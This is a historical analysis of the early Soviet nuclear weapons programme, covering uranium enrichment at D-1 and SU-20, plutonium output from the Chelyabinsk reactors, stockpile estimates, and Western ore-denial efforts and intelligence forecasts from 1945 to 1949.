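The warning about plutonium's spontaneous neutrons may have helped more than the drawings. Without it, KB-11 would probably have started with a simpler bomb that could not work with plutonium from a reactor. The fuel from F-1 was too weakly irradiated to contain much plutonium-240, the main source of these neutrons, so Soviet physicists might not have discovered the problem until Plant B delivered its first product in February 1949. The Americans discovered it in 1944 and tested an implosion bomb about a year later. KB-11 took about 31 months to go from its first plan to a finished design. If it had begun work on an implosion bomb in February 1949, it would have tested one in early 1950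 at the American pace, or finished a design in September 1951 at its own.

The later date is probably too pessimistic. Two Soviet physicists, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, had discovered spontaneous fission in uranium in 1940, so the project had people who knew to look for it. KB-11 would also have had working laboratories by 1949. Still, a delay of six months to a year from this one missing fact seems quite possible.

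Any month saved in production made the plutonium available sooner, because nothing else was delaying it. Without the American example, construction of Reactor A would probably have waited for F-1, delaying the whole sequence by about nine months and pushing the test to around May 1950.

Kurchatov chose plutonium and graphite after reading the intelligence reports, and that choice could have mattered even more. The alternatives, heavy water and enriched uranium, were not ready to supply a bomb before 1951. A project that relied on either one might well have had its first bomb in 1951 or 1952, the dates Carnegie Quarterly gives. This comparison somewhat overstates the time saved, because the Soviet Union would have given either route more resources if it had been the main one. Soviet physicists might also have discovered on their own that graphite worked, as Fermi had.

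These savings overlap, so they cannot be added together. If both the reactor and the design had been nine months later, the test would have been about nine months later, not eighteen. A reasonable estimate of the total saving is one to two years, and the larger part probably came from the early choice of plutonium and graphite. Chernyshev similarly considers intelligence paramount from 1941 to 1945 and the Soviet Union's own work more important from 1946 to 1949.

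Copying also delayed the next bomb somewhat. Khariton and Smirnov wrote that the decision to follow the American scheme forced KB-11 to slow development of its own, more efficient design. Lev Altshuler, Yakov Zeldovich and two colleagues reported in 1949, from calculations and experiments, that this design was better than the American one. KB-11 tested it in 1951. It weighed little more than half as much as RDS-1 and was twice as powerful.

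## Enriched uranium and the growth of the stockpile, 1949 to 1953

The Soviet Union first exploded a bomb containing enriched uranium in October 1951, 26 months after RDS-1. The planners had not intended such a gap. In a June 1946 resolution, the Council of Ministers had ordered both a plutonium bomb, RDS-1, and a uranium-235 bomb, RDS-2.

The delay occurred despite good intelligence. Oleynikov writes that Soviet agents had obtained very detailed information on gaseous diffusion, including blueprints of the American plant at Oak Ridge. This was more than the project had for its reactors. The intelligence also led the project to choose diffusion, because the Americans had chosen it. Around 1940 several Soviet physicists had preferred the centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope collects near the wall. Fritz Lange, a German émigré in Kharkov, experimented with one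 that weighed nearly a tonne. According to Gudin (2024), in *Employees of the Institute of Metal Physics of the Ural Branch*, Isaak Kikoin was the main person responsible for industrial enrichment. His group in Sverdlovsk began work on both methods in 1943, but the project had already turned towards diffusion.

### The diffusion plant D-1

A single pass through a porous barrier raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43%. Enriching natural uranium to 90% uranium-235 would take about 1,700 passes through perfect barriers, and a practical plant needs about twice as many. The D-1 diffusion plant, at Sverdlovsk-44 (now Novouralsk) in the Urals, had 6,200 diffusion machines, each of which had to pump a corrosive gas without leaking.

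In early 1946 Laboratory No. 2 held a competition to design the flat barriers, and fifteen organisations responded. The winner, the Moscow Combine of Hard Alloys, shook nickel powder flat in a mould and baked it until the grains partly melted together. About a tenth of the pores were too large and let both isotopes through equally. The designers compensated by running the plant at 3% to 4% of atmospheric pressure, which made the compressors work harder and let air in through any leak.

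When the operators fed gas into D-1, nothing came out at the other end. The compressor bearings soon failed because their makers had left no room for the metal to expand as it warmed. Moisture turned the uranium gas into a powder that stuck to the inside of the machines. Small losses in each machine were enough to ruin the plant, because if each stage consumed only 0.1% of the gas passing upwards, less than a fifth would survive 1,700 stages.

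The staff replaced nearly 5,000 leaky compressors and enclosed the workshops in hoods supplied with dried air. The plant then produced enriched uranium, but even two full runs through the machines gave no more than 75% uranium-235.

Oleynikov dates the start of D-1 to 1948 and the crisis to October 1948, while Podvig says the plant became operational in November 1949. The two starting dates probably refer to different stages. The CIA also believed that sections of the plant were running in 1948, but a plant this long can deliver highly enriched uranium only when nearly all of it works. But the crisis more likely came in the autumn of 1949 than in October 1948, because the repairs would then have led directly to the first production.

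Reactor A had serious faults, yet it made enough plutonium for a bomb with two channels blocked. A reactor that runs half the time makes roughly half as much plutonium, whereas a diffusion plant with a modest fault in every machine may make no weapon material at all. This probably explains much of the gap between plutonium and enriched uranium. American blueprints could show how to arrange the machines, but Soviet factories still had to build thousands of them to a standard they had not met before.

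Uranium supply did not limit production at D-1. Podvig puts the plant's initial output at about 0.178 kg of 75% enriched uranium a day, or 65 kg a year. If the waste contained 0.3% uranium-235, as he assumes for diffusion plants, this took about 12 tonnes of natural uranium a year, an amount Reactor A was designed to use in twelve days.

### From 75% to 90%

The project enriched D-1's product to weapon grade at SU-20, an electromagnetic plant in nearby Sverdlovsk-45. The machine fires electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, where the lighter ones curve more tightly and land in a separate collector. Lev Artsimovich, one of the physicists who had searched Germany in 1945, led the design. The United States had used the same method for the final enrichment of the Hiroshima bomb's uranium.

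An electromagnetic machine separates the isotopes far more sharply than a porous barrier, but it can only process what its beam carries. By 1949 the Soviet laboratory machines reached a current of about 50 milliamperes, according to *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program*, whose 1957 volume covers the German institute at Sinop on the Black Sea. A beam of that strength carries

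0.05 amperes × 213 grams a day per ampere = 10.7 grams of uranium a day.

With natural uranium, less than 0.08 grams of this would be uranium-235, compared with 8 grams with the 75% product from D-1. About 17 such beams running continuously could therefore have processed D-1's entire output. Producing the same amount from natural uranium would have taken thousands of beams, so SU-20 was useful only because D-1 had already done most of the enrichment.

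Oleynikov says that SU-20 was commissioned in 1948. Other accounts date its operation from 1950, which fits its role better because D-1 had no product to send before the end of 1949. It performed poorly even then. In mid-1951, a few months before the test, the project decided to rebuild it to separate light isotopes. *Завод №814 в Атомном проекте СССР* (Баташов, Кащеев and Кузнецов, 2007) collects the government's decisions on the plant and lists its two products as uranium-235 and lithium-6, which the designers needed for the hydrogen bomb.

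At its initial rate, D-1 would have made about 100 kg of 75% uranium by the summer of 1951. Even allowing for stoppages, this should have been more than enough for one test, so SU-20 may have been the slower of the two plants. New and improved machines later increased D-1's capacity, and Podvig reports that by the end of 1952 it could produce tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year.

### What the German scientists contributed

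About 300 Germans worked at Manfred von Ardenne's institute at Sinop by the late 1940s, and a second institute nearby, under the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz, also worked on enrichment. Their best-known product was a tubular barrier, which Peter Thiessen's group at Sinop began developing in 1947. The group took a nickel mesh with 10,000 holes per square centimetre, coated it with nickel powder, baked it, and welded it into tubes. Soviet industry could not draw the wire finely enough, so for some time the mesh came from Berlin. Reinhold Reichmann, a former pharmacist in Hertz's institute, mixed nickel powder with clove oil and squeezed the mixture out as a tube that needed no welding.

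Both barriers worked at about twice the pressure of the flat Soviet ones. According to Oleynikov, this could raise a plant's capacity by a factor of 2 to 2.5 if its compressors could handle it. Among the German contributions, the CIA ranked Thiessen's barrier second, after the uranium metal work at Elektrostal. But the first plant to use the tubular barriers was D-3, which opened in 1952 or 1953. The CIA's informants agreed that the Soviets had designed and made the barriers in D-1 themselves. The German barriers therefore helped to expand enrichment after the 1951 test but were not used to produce the uranium for it.

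The Germans helped D-1 in other ways. Hertz, his colleague Heinz Barwich and the Soviet theorist Krutkov worked out how to keep the flow stable across thousands of connected machines. Werner Schuetze designed the instrument that measured the plant's enrichment. During the crisis Hertz, Barwich and Thiessen spent more than a month at the site, and Thiessen and the Soviet professor Karzhavin proposed treating the insides of the machines with hot fluorine and air to protect them from corrosion. In 1951 Thiessen received a first-class Stalin Prize, and Hertz, Barwich and Krutkov shared a second-class one.

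Kruglov, in *Center 813 Producing 235U*, calls the German contribution "obviously overestimated" in a foreign account that credits Thiessen with designing a prototype plant, assembled in 1949, that enriched uranium to between 50% and 90%. He is right about the plant, because D-1's machines and barriers were Soviet. But his objection does not apply to the Germans' more limited help with corrosion and flow control, which Oleynikov documents from both Russian and German sources.

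Von Ardenne's electromagnetic work had less effect. His group's magnet at Sinop was too small, so in late 1947 the project moved most of the work to a larger one in Leningrad. The CIA report says that a Soviet specialist there, Vekshinskiy, knew that the Germans' magnet was badly adjusted and did not tell them. With a German ion source and a properly adjusted magnet, he got twice the separation. This story comes from the Germans, who had been blamed for the failure, but the report still considers any large direct contribution by them questionable. Its informants believed that the Soviet Union had built no electromagnetic production plant, but the CIA thought it possible that the process was working in combination with diffusion, as SU-20 had done.

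Another group at Sinop, under Max Steenbeck, revived the centrifuge. In March 1948 Steenbeck returned from Moscow with an ultimatum to separate uranium by 1 April or stop, and his team succeeded on 21 March. When he heard in 1950 that D-1 could not reach 90%, he wrote twice to Beria proposing a centrifuge plant to finish the enrichment. A pilot centrifuge plant did not open until 1957. Centrifuges eventually replaced all the Soviet diffusion plants, but relying on them in the 1940s would almost certainly have delayed enriched uranium further.

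### Why one bomb was not an arsenal

By the end of 1949 Reactor A had formed 35.5 kg of plutonium, enough for four charges the size of the one in RDS-1 after processing losses, or five and a half without them. Diakov reports that about 13% of the plutonium in the fuel went into waste in the early 1950s, and he estimates from American experience that another 5% was lost in making the metal parts. Some of the 35.5 kg was also still in the reactor at the end of 1949.

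Wikipedia's *Joe 1* states that a pilot series of five RDS-1 bombs was complete by March 1950. These five and the bomb tested in August 1949 would have needed 38.4 kg of plutonium, more than the reactor had formed by the end of 1949. The five were probably complete except for some of their plutonium. The 1946 resolution had called for KB-11 to deliver five bombs in that state, and the designers could build casings and explosives much faster than Chelyabinsk-40 could supply the plutonium.

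In March 1949 the government ordered 20 bombs a year. To supply enough plutonium for them after losses, the reactors had to make about 155 kg a year, eight times what Reactor A made in 1949. This required new reactors.

### The AV reactors

The decision to build the three AV reactors at Chelyabinsk-40 came on 25 September 1948, when Reactor A had been running for only three months. Each AV reactor had 1,996 channels, compared with 1,149 in Reactor A, and a design power of 300 megawatts instead of 100. Each channel had its own leak detector, and the operators could change a leaking tube without shutting down the reactor. At Reactor A, the same repair had stopped production for more than two months.

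The first AV reactor started on 5 April 1950, the second on 6 April 1951 and the third on 15 September 1952. The first took 18 months from order to start, eight fewer than Reactor A, although it was three times as powerful. In its first year at design power, an AV reactor made about 260 grams of plutonium a day, or 95 kg a year, enough for about 12 RDS-1 charges after losses.

Diakov's reconstruction gives the following amounts of plutonium, in kilograms. The heavy-water reactor is the one that started in October 1951.

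| Year | Reactor A | AV-1 | AV-2 | AV-3 | Heavy-water reactor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 16.5 | – | – | – | – | 16.5 |
| 1949 | 19 | – | – | – | – | 19 |
| 1950 | 30 | 39 | – | – | – | 69 |
| 1951 | 58 | 100 | 50 | – | 3 | 211 |
| 1952 | 58 | 100 | 100 | 24 | 25 | 307 |
| 1953 | 58 | 108 | 108 | 20 | 25 | 319 |

AV-1 made only 39 kg of plutonium in its first nine months, about 150 days' worth at 260 grams a day, so it must have taken some time to reach full power. The third reactor's figures are low because it also made tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen for thermonuclear weapons, and this used neutrons that would otherwise have produced plutonium.

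Reactor A tripled its output between 1949 and 1951. Kurchatov proposed running it at 170 to 190 megawatts in winter and 140 to 150 in summer, when the warmer lake water cooled the fuel less well. He also proposed leaving the fuel in for longer, once the designers had found that a bomb could tolerate more plutonium-240. From 1950 each tonne discharged from the reactor contained about 0.17 kg of plutonium, roughly twice as much as in the first irradiation, so one RDS-1 charge needed about 38 tonnes of uranium, before losses, instead of 80.

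This change saved a great deal of ore. If the other reactors achieved the same plutonium content, the 307 kg of plutonium made in 1952 came from about 1,800 tonnes of uranium. At the original design figure of 0.1 kg a tonne, it would have taken more than 3,000 tonnes. All the mines available to the Soviet Union had produced 2,057 tonnes in 1950, and output at Wismut was still rising. If the reactors had gone on using fuel as inefficiently as in 1948, the supply of ore could well have limited the size of the stockpile, although it had not determined the date of the first bomb.

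### Soviet and American numbers

Russia has not published a count of its early bombs. The most widely used estimates are by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, while the American figures are declassified official totals. The table compares both with the number of RDS-1 charges that Soviet plutonium could have supplied. This number allows for the losses above and counts only plutonium formed by the middle of each year, because fuel took about six months to pass through irradiation, cooling, separation and metalworking. It is a running total that includes charges exploded in tests.

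| End of year | RDS-1 charges possible | Soviet bombs, estimated | American bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 3 | 1 | 170 |
| 1950 | 9 | 5 | 299 |
| 1951 | 27 | 25 | 438 |
| 1952 | 60 | 50 | 841 |
| 1953 | 100 | 120 | 1,169 |

The stockpile estimates fit the plutonium supply well until 1952. This fit is weaker support for the estimates than it seems, because analysts base them partly on production. But it does show that this many bombs could have been built without enriched uranium. The estimate for 1953 is higher than the plutonium supply would allow at 6.4 kg a bomb, so if it is right, some of the bombs must have contained less plutonium.

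Serial production of RDS-1 began in December 1951, at the end of the first year in which the reactors formed enough plutonium for 20 bombs. For more than two years after its first test, the Soviet Union therefore had a proven design and an order for an assembly plant but few weapons. The United States had 170 bombs when the Soviet Union had perhaps one. The difference grew every year until 1953, although the ratio fell to about ten to one.

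### More bombs from the same material

Designers could also increase the stockpile by using plutonium more efficiently. Completely splitting a kilogram of plutonium releases as much energy as about 17,000 tonnes of TNT. RDS-1 exploded with the force of about 20,000 tonnes, so it split at most 1.2 kg of its 6.4 kg of plutonium, less than a fifth. The explosion blew the rest apart before it could react. KB-11's own design, tested in September 1951, was twice as powerful. If it contained the same amount of plutonium, it split more than a third of the metal. Designers can also use such an improvement to match the old bomb's power with less plutonium.

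The bomb of October 1951 saved plutonium in another way. Oleynikov notes that it used uranium-235 parts, and it combined them with plutonium in a single charge. RDS-2, as ordered in 1946, would have relied on uranium alone. A Hiroshima-type bomb contained about 64 kg of enriched uranium, so D-1 would initially have supplied enough for about one a year. With combined charges, the same amount of uranium could go into several bombs. The Americans had tested combined charges in 1948, and these helped their stockpile grow so quickly in 1949.

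Enriched uranium saved little plutonium at first. Its critical mass, the amount that can sustain a chain reaction, is roughly three times that of the plutonium used in a bomb. If replacing 1 kg of plutonium took 3 kg of uranium, D-1 and SU-20 could have saved at most 18 kg of plutonium a year, enough for about three RDS-1 charges. The reactors formed more than ten times that amount of plutonium in 1951.

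D-3 changed this by increasing enrichment capacity sixfold. On Podvig's estimate of that capacity, the two diffusion plants together could make about 300 kg of 90% uranium a year, enough to replace the plutonium in about 16 RDS-1 charges. Fissile material was still so scarce that the government accounted for it bomb by bomb. The Council of Ministers' decision on the 1953 tests, translated in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Amounts of fissile materials in early Soviet nuclear devices* (2012), details the amounts in the weapons.

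## The Western attempt to deny ore, and the forecasts built on it

While the Soviet Union was searching for uranium, the United States and Britain were secretly trying to buy up the rest of the world's supply. General Groves directed the buying. He and most American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union had very little ore, which helped convince them that a Soviet bomb was many years away.

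### The Combined Development Trust

Groves first had to find out where the uranium was. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes a secret survey, code-named Murray Hill Area, in which his staff reviewed tens of thousands of documents and compiled information on more than fifty countries.

In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill created the Combined Development Trust to acquire uranium and thorium outside their own territories. Thorium is a metal that a reactor can turn into uranium-233, another fissile material. According to *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945), the Trust had $25 million, half from each government. Groves chaired it, and the other members were two Americans, two Britons and a Canadian mining expert. According to the museum, the American bomb project moved tens of millions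 of dollars through Groves's personal bank account to hide the spending from Congress.

The richest known ore was in the Belgian Congo. *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs to the American Ambassador* (Paul-Henri Spaak, 1944) sets out the terms of a secret agreement from September 1944. Belgium would deliver ore containing 3,440,000 pounds of uranium oxide, and the American and British governments would have first refusal on Congolese ore until ten years after the contract ended. That much oxide contains about 1,300 tonnes of uranium, enough to fill Reactor A ten times. It was also more uranium than the Soviet Union had obtained from all sources by the time that reactor started.

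The Trust was also meant to supply the American project. Groves told Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, in April 1945 that Congolese ore would keep the United States from using up North American deposits during the war. By the end of the year, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, he was seeking exclusive control of all deposits "wherever they might be situated". The committee, which supervised the Trust, approved. Groves hoped to mine out the Congo deposits within ten years. The Trust was also trying to gain control of Portuguese uranium, and Britain was negotiating over thorium sands in the Indian state of Travancore, where mining had stopped in the meantime.

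### What the 97% covered

Groves (1945) summarised the survey on 3 December 1945 in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*. His best-known figure, that the Trust's group of countries controlled 97% of the world's uranium, covered only output from countries already producing. He gave much lower shares for ore that other countries might mine later.

| Uranium | Trust countries | Elsewhere |
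|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing | 97% | 3% |
| Large lower-grade deposits ready for early commercial development | 60%, in South Africa | 40%, in Sweden |
| Large low-grade deposits usable in ten years or more, regardless of cost | 35%, in the United States and India | 65%, in the Soviet Union and Argentina |

Groves therefore knew that the Soviet Union had low-grade ore, but he discounted it because he thought nobody could use it "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". The committee heard that developing such deposits would take a revolution in extraction technique. The Soviet Union instead sent more people to dig and accepted the poor yield.

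Groves made a more serious mistake about territory the Red Army already occupied. He thought undiscovered deposits were likely in China, Manchuria and Portuguese West Africa, but did not mention Saxony, where a Soviet unit had been prospecting since September. Czechoslovakia had promised the Soviet Union all of Jáchymov's uranium ten days before his letter.

Groves also assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. The Soviet Union already had more than twice that from Germany and Czechoslovakia, so by his standard it had enough to begin.

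### Groves's twenty years

*How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, collects three forecasts that Groves made in the autumn of 1945. In September he told the War Department that the Soviet Union would need three years for the science and five for the industrial problems if it made a major effort, or seven to ten at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another great power would need five to twenty years. In November he told the Senate that the Soviet Union would need fifteen to twenty years if it worked in complete secrecy, "more likely the latter".

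In public, Groves based these forecasts on the damaged Soviet economy and his low opinion of Soviet engineers. He could not mention the uranium monopoly because it was secret. Gordin thinks knowledge of that monopoly helps explain why people with more access to secrets tended to give longer forecasts. This seems likely in Groves's case, since he gave his longest forecast four days before he signed the letter on world supply. But his doubts about Soviet industry alone could have led him to a long forecast.

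In June 1948, Groves still based his forecast on the difficulty of building the industry. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* quotes an article in which he argued that the Soviet Union would have needed more than a decade even if it had received "complete blueprints" on the day Japan surrendered. The Oak Ridge diffusion plant alone had required 12,000 construction drawings. With the stolen bomb design, the Soviet Union took about four years. Groves was right that building the industry would take most of the time, but he greatly overestimated how long it would take.

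Stimson expected a shorter monopoly. In April 1945 he told Truman, the new president, that the necessary raw materials were only "temporarily" in American and British hands and that cheaper production methods would probably appear (Stimson 1945, *Stimson Memo of Discussion with Truman*).

### Calcium from Bitterfeld

Western analysts had almost no sources inside the Soviet atomic project, so they looked for unusual purchases. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported in Berlin that the Bitterfeld works in the Soviet zone was producing 500 kg of calcium metal a day for shipment east. Henry Lowenhaupt, who worked on the case, later described it for the CIA.

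By mid-January his section knew that the Soviets had ordered 30 tonnes of distilled calcium a month. During the war Bitterfeld had produced about 5 tonnes a month of less pure calcium for radio tubes, and American industry used only three to five tons a year outside the atomic programme. The British surveyed other uses of calcium to make sure they were not misreading the order. The analysts knew that Auer had used calcium to make uranium metal, and that Riehl was now working for the Soviet Union.

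Western intelligence still had to find the factory. The first report named Zaporozhe, in Ukraine, as the destination, and later reports named several other cities. A German physicist who had visited Riehl placed him at Elektrostal. Lowenhaupt adds in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* that the British had learned that a ten-ton wagon of Jáchymov ore went there every ten days. An agent at Bitterfeld then obtained a record of three wagons of calcium leaving for Elektrostal on 26 July 1947. These shipments made it clear that Elektrostal had a production plant.

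The analysts estimated its capacity from the amount of calcium. Making uranium metal takes two calcium atoms for each uranium atom, so a tonne of calcium can produce just under three tonnes of uranium at most. The analysts assumed two, which meant that 30 tonnes of calcium a month would produce 60 tonnes of uranium. In a report of 1 June 1947, they inferred that the Soviet Union was building two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts.

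But they also thought the Soviet Union had only 514 tons of uranium oxide and another 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves. According to figures American analysts used two years later, two such reactors would need 200 tons to start and 500 tons a year after that, so the ore would have lasted about five years. The report called it "particularly significant" that Soviet ore could not support such a project. The report kept the ore estimate and concluded that the programme was going badly.

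The oxide estimate, equivalent to roughly 400 tonnes of uranium, was fairly close to the 510 or so tonnes the Soviet Union had obtained from captured stocks and mines. The estimate of reserves was far too low, since Wismut alone later produced about a hundred times the estimated amount.

Donald Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, finds it incredible that the analysts made so little use of the Bitterfeld evidence. He is right that it should have made them question the ore figures, but it was a badly misleading measure of current production. The calcium order reflected what the Soviet Union wanted to build and could not finish until years later. In 1947 Elektrostal made about 8 to 13 tonnes of metal a month, not 60, and the first reactor had a power of 100 megawatts.

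The changing purity requirements were a better clue to the date. In November 1946 the Soviets set theoretical limits on impurities in the calcium, and in February 1947 they replaced them with more realistic ones. The analysts attributed the change to measurements on a small test assembly, but the F-1 reactor had already started in December 1946. Lowenhaupt concluded that their guesses had been running six months late.

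### Embargoes and an abandoned sabotage plan

The Bitterfeld engineers also revealed that in 1947 the plant was short of heat-resistant steel for its containers, and that a firm at Wetzlar in the American zone was late delivering vacuum pumps. American military headquarters stopped shipments of both to the Soviet zone. The United States had already restricted exports of vacuum pumps in April 1946, blocking an order from Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York.

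Lowenhaupt called the controls' effect on the Soviet programme "problematical". They may have slowed the calcium works, but there is no sign that a shortage of calcium delayed Elektrostal. Nor did they stop a Soviet purchasing group in the United States from buying about $3 million worth of goods apparently meant for the atomic programme between December 1946 and June 1948, including machinery for a complete plant to extract radium from uranium waste. The British and Americans gained more from watching Bitterfeld than from obstructing it, since by 1948 a British agent was supplying box-by-box shipping records.

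That agent was also central to a sabotage plan, Operation Spanner. In the spring of 1948 Eric Welsh, who led British atomic intelligence, suggested adding boron to the calcium so that it would spoil the uranium. Ordinary boron might show up in a chemical test, but the Americans had boron containing nearly 90% boron-10, the isotope that absorbs neutrons, compared with 20% in nature. About a quarter as much of it would do the same damage. The Americans sent some to the British without keeping records.

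Bitterfeld then stopped distilling calcium for a year. The agent refused to put enough boron into the undistilled metal for fear of discovery. The Soviet test ended the plan, and the boron went back to the United States.

Operation Spanner would probably have done little to delay the first bomb. Reactor A already had its fuel by June 1948, when the British and Americans were still exchanging calcium samples to check their boron measurements. The planners also knew that a neutron-absorption test would expose the contaminated uranium, and F-1 was available for such a test. At worst, the Soviet Union would have lost some fuel it needed for the repairs to Reactor A.

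### The forecasts, 1945 to 1949

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates produced most of the American intelligence forecasts. Steury gives the forecasts from 1946 onwards, and Gordin gives the earlier ones and those by scientists.

| Date | Forecaster | First Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | Perhaps six years |
| November 1945 | Groves | 15 to 20 years |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | About 1951 |
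| 31 October 1946 | American intelligence | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | American intelligence | January 1950 at the earliest |
| 15 December 1947 | American intelligence | Almost certainly not before 1951, doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | American intelligence | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 |
| 24 August 1949 | American intelligence | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

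The June 1947 forecast assumed that the Soviet Union had just reached the stage of Fermi's first reactor and would move at the American pace from there. The Americans had taken 31 months to go from that reactor in December 1942 to their first test in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950.

If the analysts had known when F-1 started, the same method would have given a test date of early August 1949, three weeks before the actual test. This accuracy is partly luck, since the Soviet Union already had the bomb design but had more trouble with its reactor than the United States did. Still, the analysts could have come much closer without knowing anything about Soviet ore.

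Later forecasts were worse because the analysts expected the Soviet Union to be slower than the United States had been. Steury thinks they probably expected this because they believed the Soviet Union was cut off from foreign supplies. A March 1948 report assumed that export controls were causing equipment shortages in Soviet atomic plants. The analysts also judged that the lack of rich ore cancelled out any benefit from German scientists or espionage.

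Some of the analysts' information was good. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) reported to President Truman that the "highest Soviet authority" had been disturbed by slow progress in the summer of 1947. That fits Beria's visit to the Reactor A site at about that time. But they took no account of what Soviet spies had learned, so they could not tell how much of the remaining work the Soviet Union could skip.

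The CIA repeated the mid-1953 date on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it. Burr (2009) quotes the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, telling Congress in October that the error was only "a few months". This understated the error, since even the earliest date forecast was about ten months after the test, and the most probable date, mid-1953, was nearly four years after it.

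### How ore entered the forecasts

Forecasters who expected ore to be scarce still predicted different dates for the first bomb. The British estimated January 1951, mainly because of a shortage of uranium, but this was two and a half years earlier than the date the Americans considered most probable. In July 1948 the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet uranium reserves but did not change its forecast date for the first bomb. It raised only its estimate of the 1955 stockpile, to a maximum of 50 bombs if the first came in 1950, or 20 if it came in 1953.

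The same pattern appears in a note by Gordon Arneson of the State Department on the estimate of 1 July 1949. The table below converts his figures for uranium oxide to tonnes of uranium, assuming he used American short tons. The right-hand column gives the mining figures reported after the Cold War.

| Uranium, tonnes | Estimate of July 1949 | Reported output |
|---|---|---|
| Saxony, per year | 190–310 | 768 |
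| Czechoslovakia, per year | 150–190 | 147 |
| Soviet Union, per year | 80–120 | 279 |
| All sources, per year | 440–650 | 1,267 |
| Total obtained by mid-1949 | 1,020–1,650 | 1,951 |

The estimate was accurate for Czechoslovakia but less than half the reported output for Saxony. Part of the difference may arise because one figure counts uranium before milling and the other after. If milling lost half the uranium, total production would fall within the estimated range, but Saxony's output would still exceed the estimate for Saxony. The forecast that Saxony's deposits would run out in about a year was wrong however the uranium was counted, since Wismut's output kept rising in 1950 and mining continued for four decades.

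In mid-1949, Western analysts thought the Soviet Union had enough ore for 850 tons of uranium metal, while the evidence from calcium indicated 1,500 tons. Even the lower amount would have filled Reactor A several times and allowed for a bomb. Elektrostal's known deliveries suggest that it had made only 300 to 400 tonnes by mid-1949. The analysts had underestimated the ore but overestimated how much of it the Soviet Union had turned into metal.

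The analysts named heavy water as the more immediate limit. Intelligence had found proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme but, in Arneson's words, "not even low grade rumors" of reactor-grade graphite. If the Soviet Union was using only heavy-water reactors, he wrote, it could not have enough plutonium before mid-1951. The analysts did not rule out a graphite reactor, and they kept mid-1950 as the earliest date because they had evidence of a finished plant that looked suitable for extracting plutonium.

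After the test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, blamed the ore estimates, complaining that analysts had based them entirely on "geologic reasoning" from before the war. This is a fair criticism of the estimates and of the general belief that Soviet ore was scarce. It explains less about the forecast date, because the analysts had other mistaken reasons for thinking a bomb was several years away.

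### Why the scientists came closer

Szilard, Bethe and Seitz were off by about two years in their forecasts of the first Soviet bomb. Bethe and Seitz had considered access to uranium along with scientific talent, industry and motive. Many American physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and knew how good they were. In Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable Nuclear Spies*, two contributors suggest another explanation for the government's mistaken forecasts, which is that it excluded outside scientists from its atomic intelligence work after the war. According to Steury, however, the CIA's analysts included nuclear physicists and engineers, so a lack of scientific training cannot have been the problem.

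Some eminent scientists overestimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. Arthur Compton, who had directed wartime reactor research in Chicago, said in 1948 that a Soviet bomb was at least four years away and that he would not be surprised if it took until 1970. Robert Oppenheimer thought the Soviet Union would not have one "for a long time to come".

Gordin argues that Groves correctly identified the main obstacles, including uranium and heavy industry, but failed to consider how ruthlessly Stalin would overcome them. He also warns that forecasts of "five years" often referred to different achievements, and that people who repeated the figure tended to restart the count from the time they repeated it. The shorter forecasts were more accurate, but this does not prove that the people who made them understood the Soviet project better.

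TIME's *Russian Manhattan Project* quotes a report by RAND, an American research institute, which suggested with hindsight that the real surprise was that the Soviet Union had taken as long as four years. RAND reasoned that the Soviet Union had not started from nothing in 1945.

### What denial achieved

Gordin believes that American control of uranium significantly hampered the Soviet project. This is most plausible for 1943 to 1945, when Kurchatov had only a few tonnes. Rich ore from the Congo would have let his laboratory start practising with uranium metal much sooner. But the Soviet Union also gave the work few resources during the war and had not developed its own deposits.

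The Western attempt to deny ore after 1945 probably did not delay the first Soviet bomb. Even if the Soviet Union had bought all 1,300 tonnes covered by the Congo contract, most of the ore would have sat unused until the plant at Elektrostal could turn it into metal. The project had enough uranium for its first two reactors more than a year before Reactor A started.

The best evidence that denying ore worked is the uranium compound that an American team removed from Stassfurt in 1945. It contained roughly 750 tonnes of uranium, about as much as all the mines under Soviet control produced from the start of 1946 to the middle of 1948. With that stock, Soviet planners might have built a second reactor alongside the first instead of waiting until September 1948 to order more reactors. There is no direct evidence that a shortage of ore stopped them, but having little uranium gave them good reason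 to start with one reactor.

Denial could also have limited the stockpile if Saxony had been as poor in uranium as Groves assumed. Mines inside the Soviet Union produced 417 tonnes in 1950. At the improved rate of 0.17 kg of plutonium per tonne, that would have yielded about 71 kg before losses, a third of what Soviet reactors formed in 1951. The Soviet Union would have put more effort into its own deposits, but its geologists had not yet found the largest ones. It was therefore reasonable in 1944 to think controlling the world's known ore might keep a Soviet arsenal small for some years.

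The policy also gave the United States a large supply of uranium for its own bombs, which would have justified buying the Congo ore even if the purchases had no effect on the Soviet Union. The policy was a weaker reason to expect a long monopoly. Groves had written in December 1945 that complete control of the world's uranium was impossible, yet later analysts often treated the supplies they knew about as an upper limit on what the Soviet Union could obtain.

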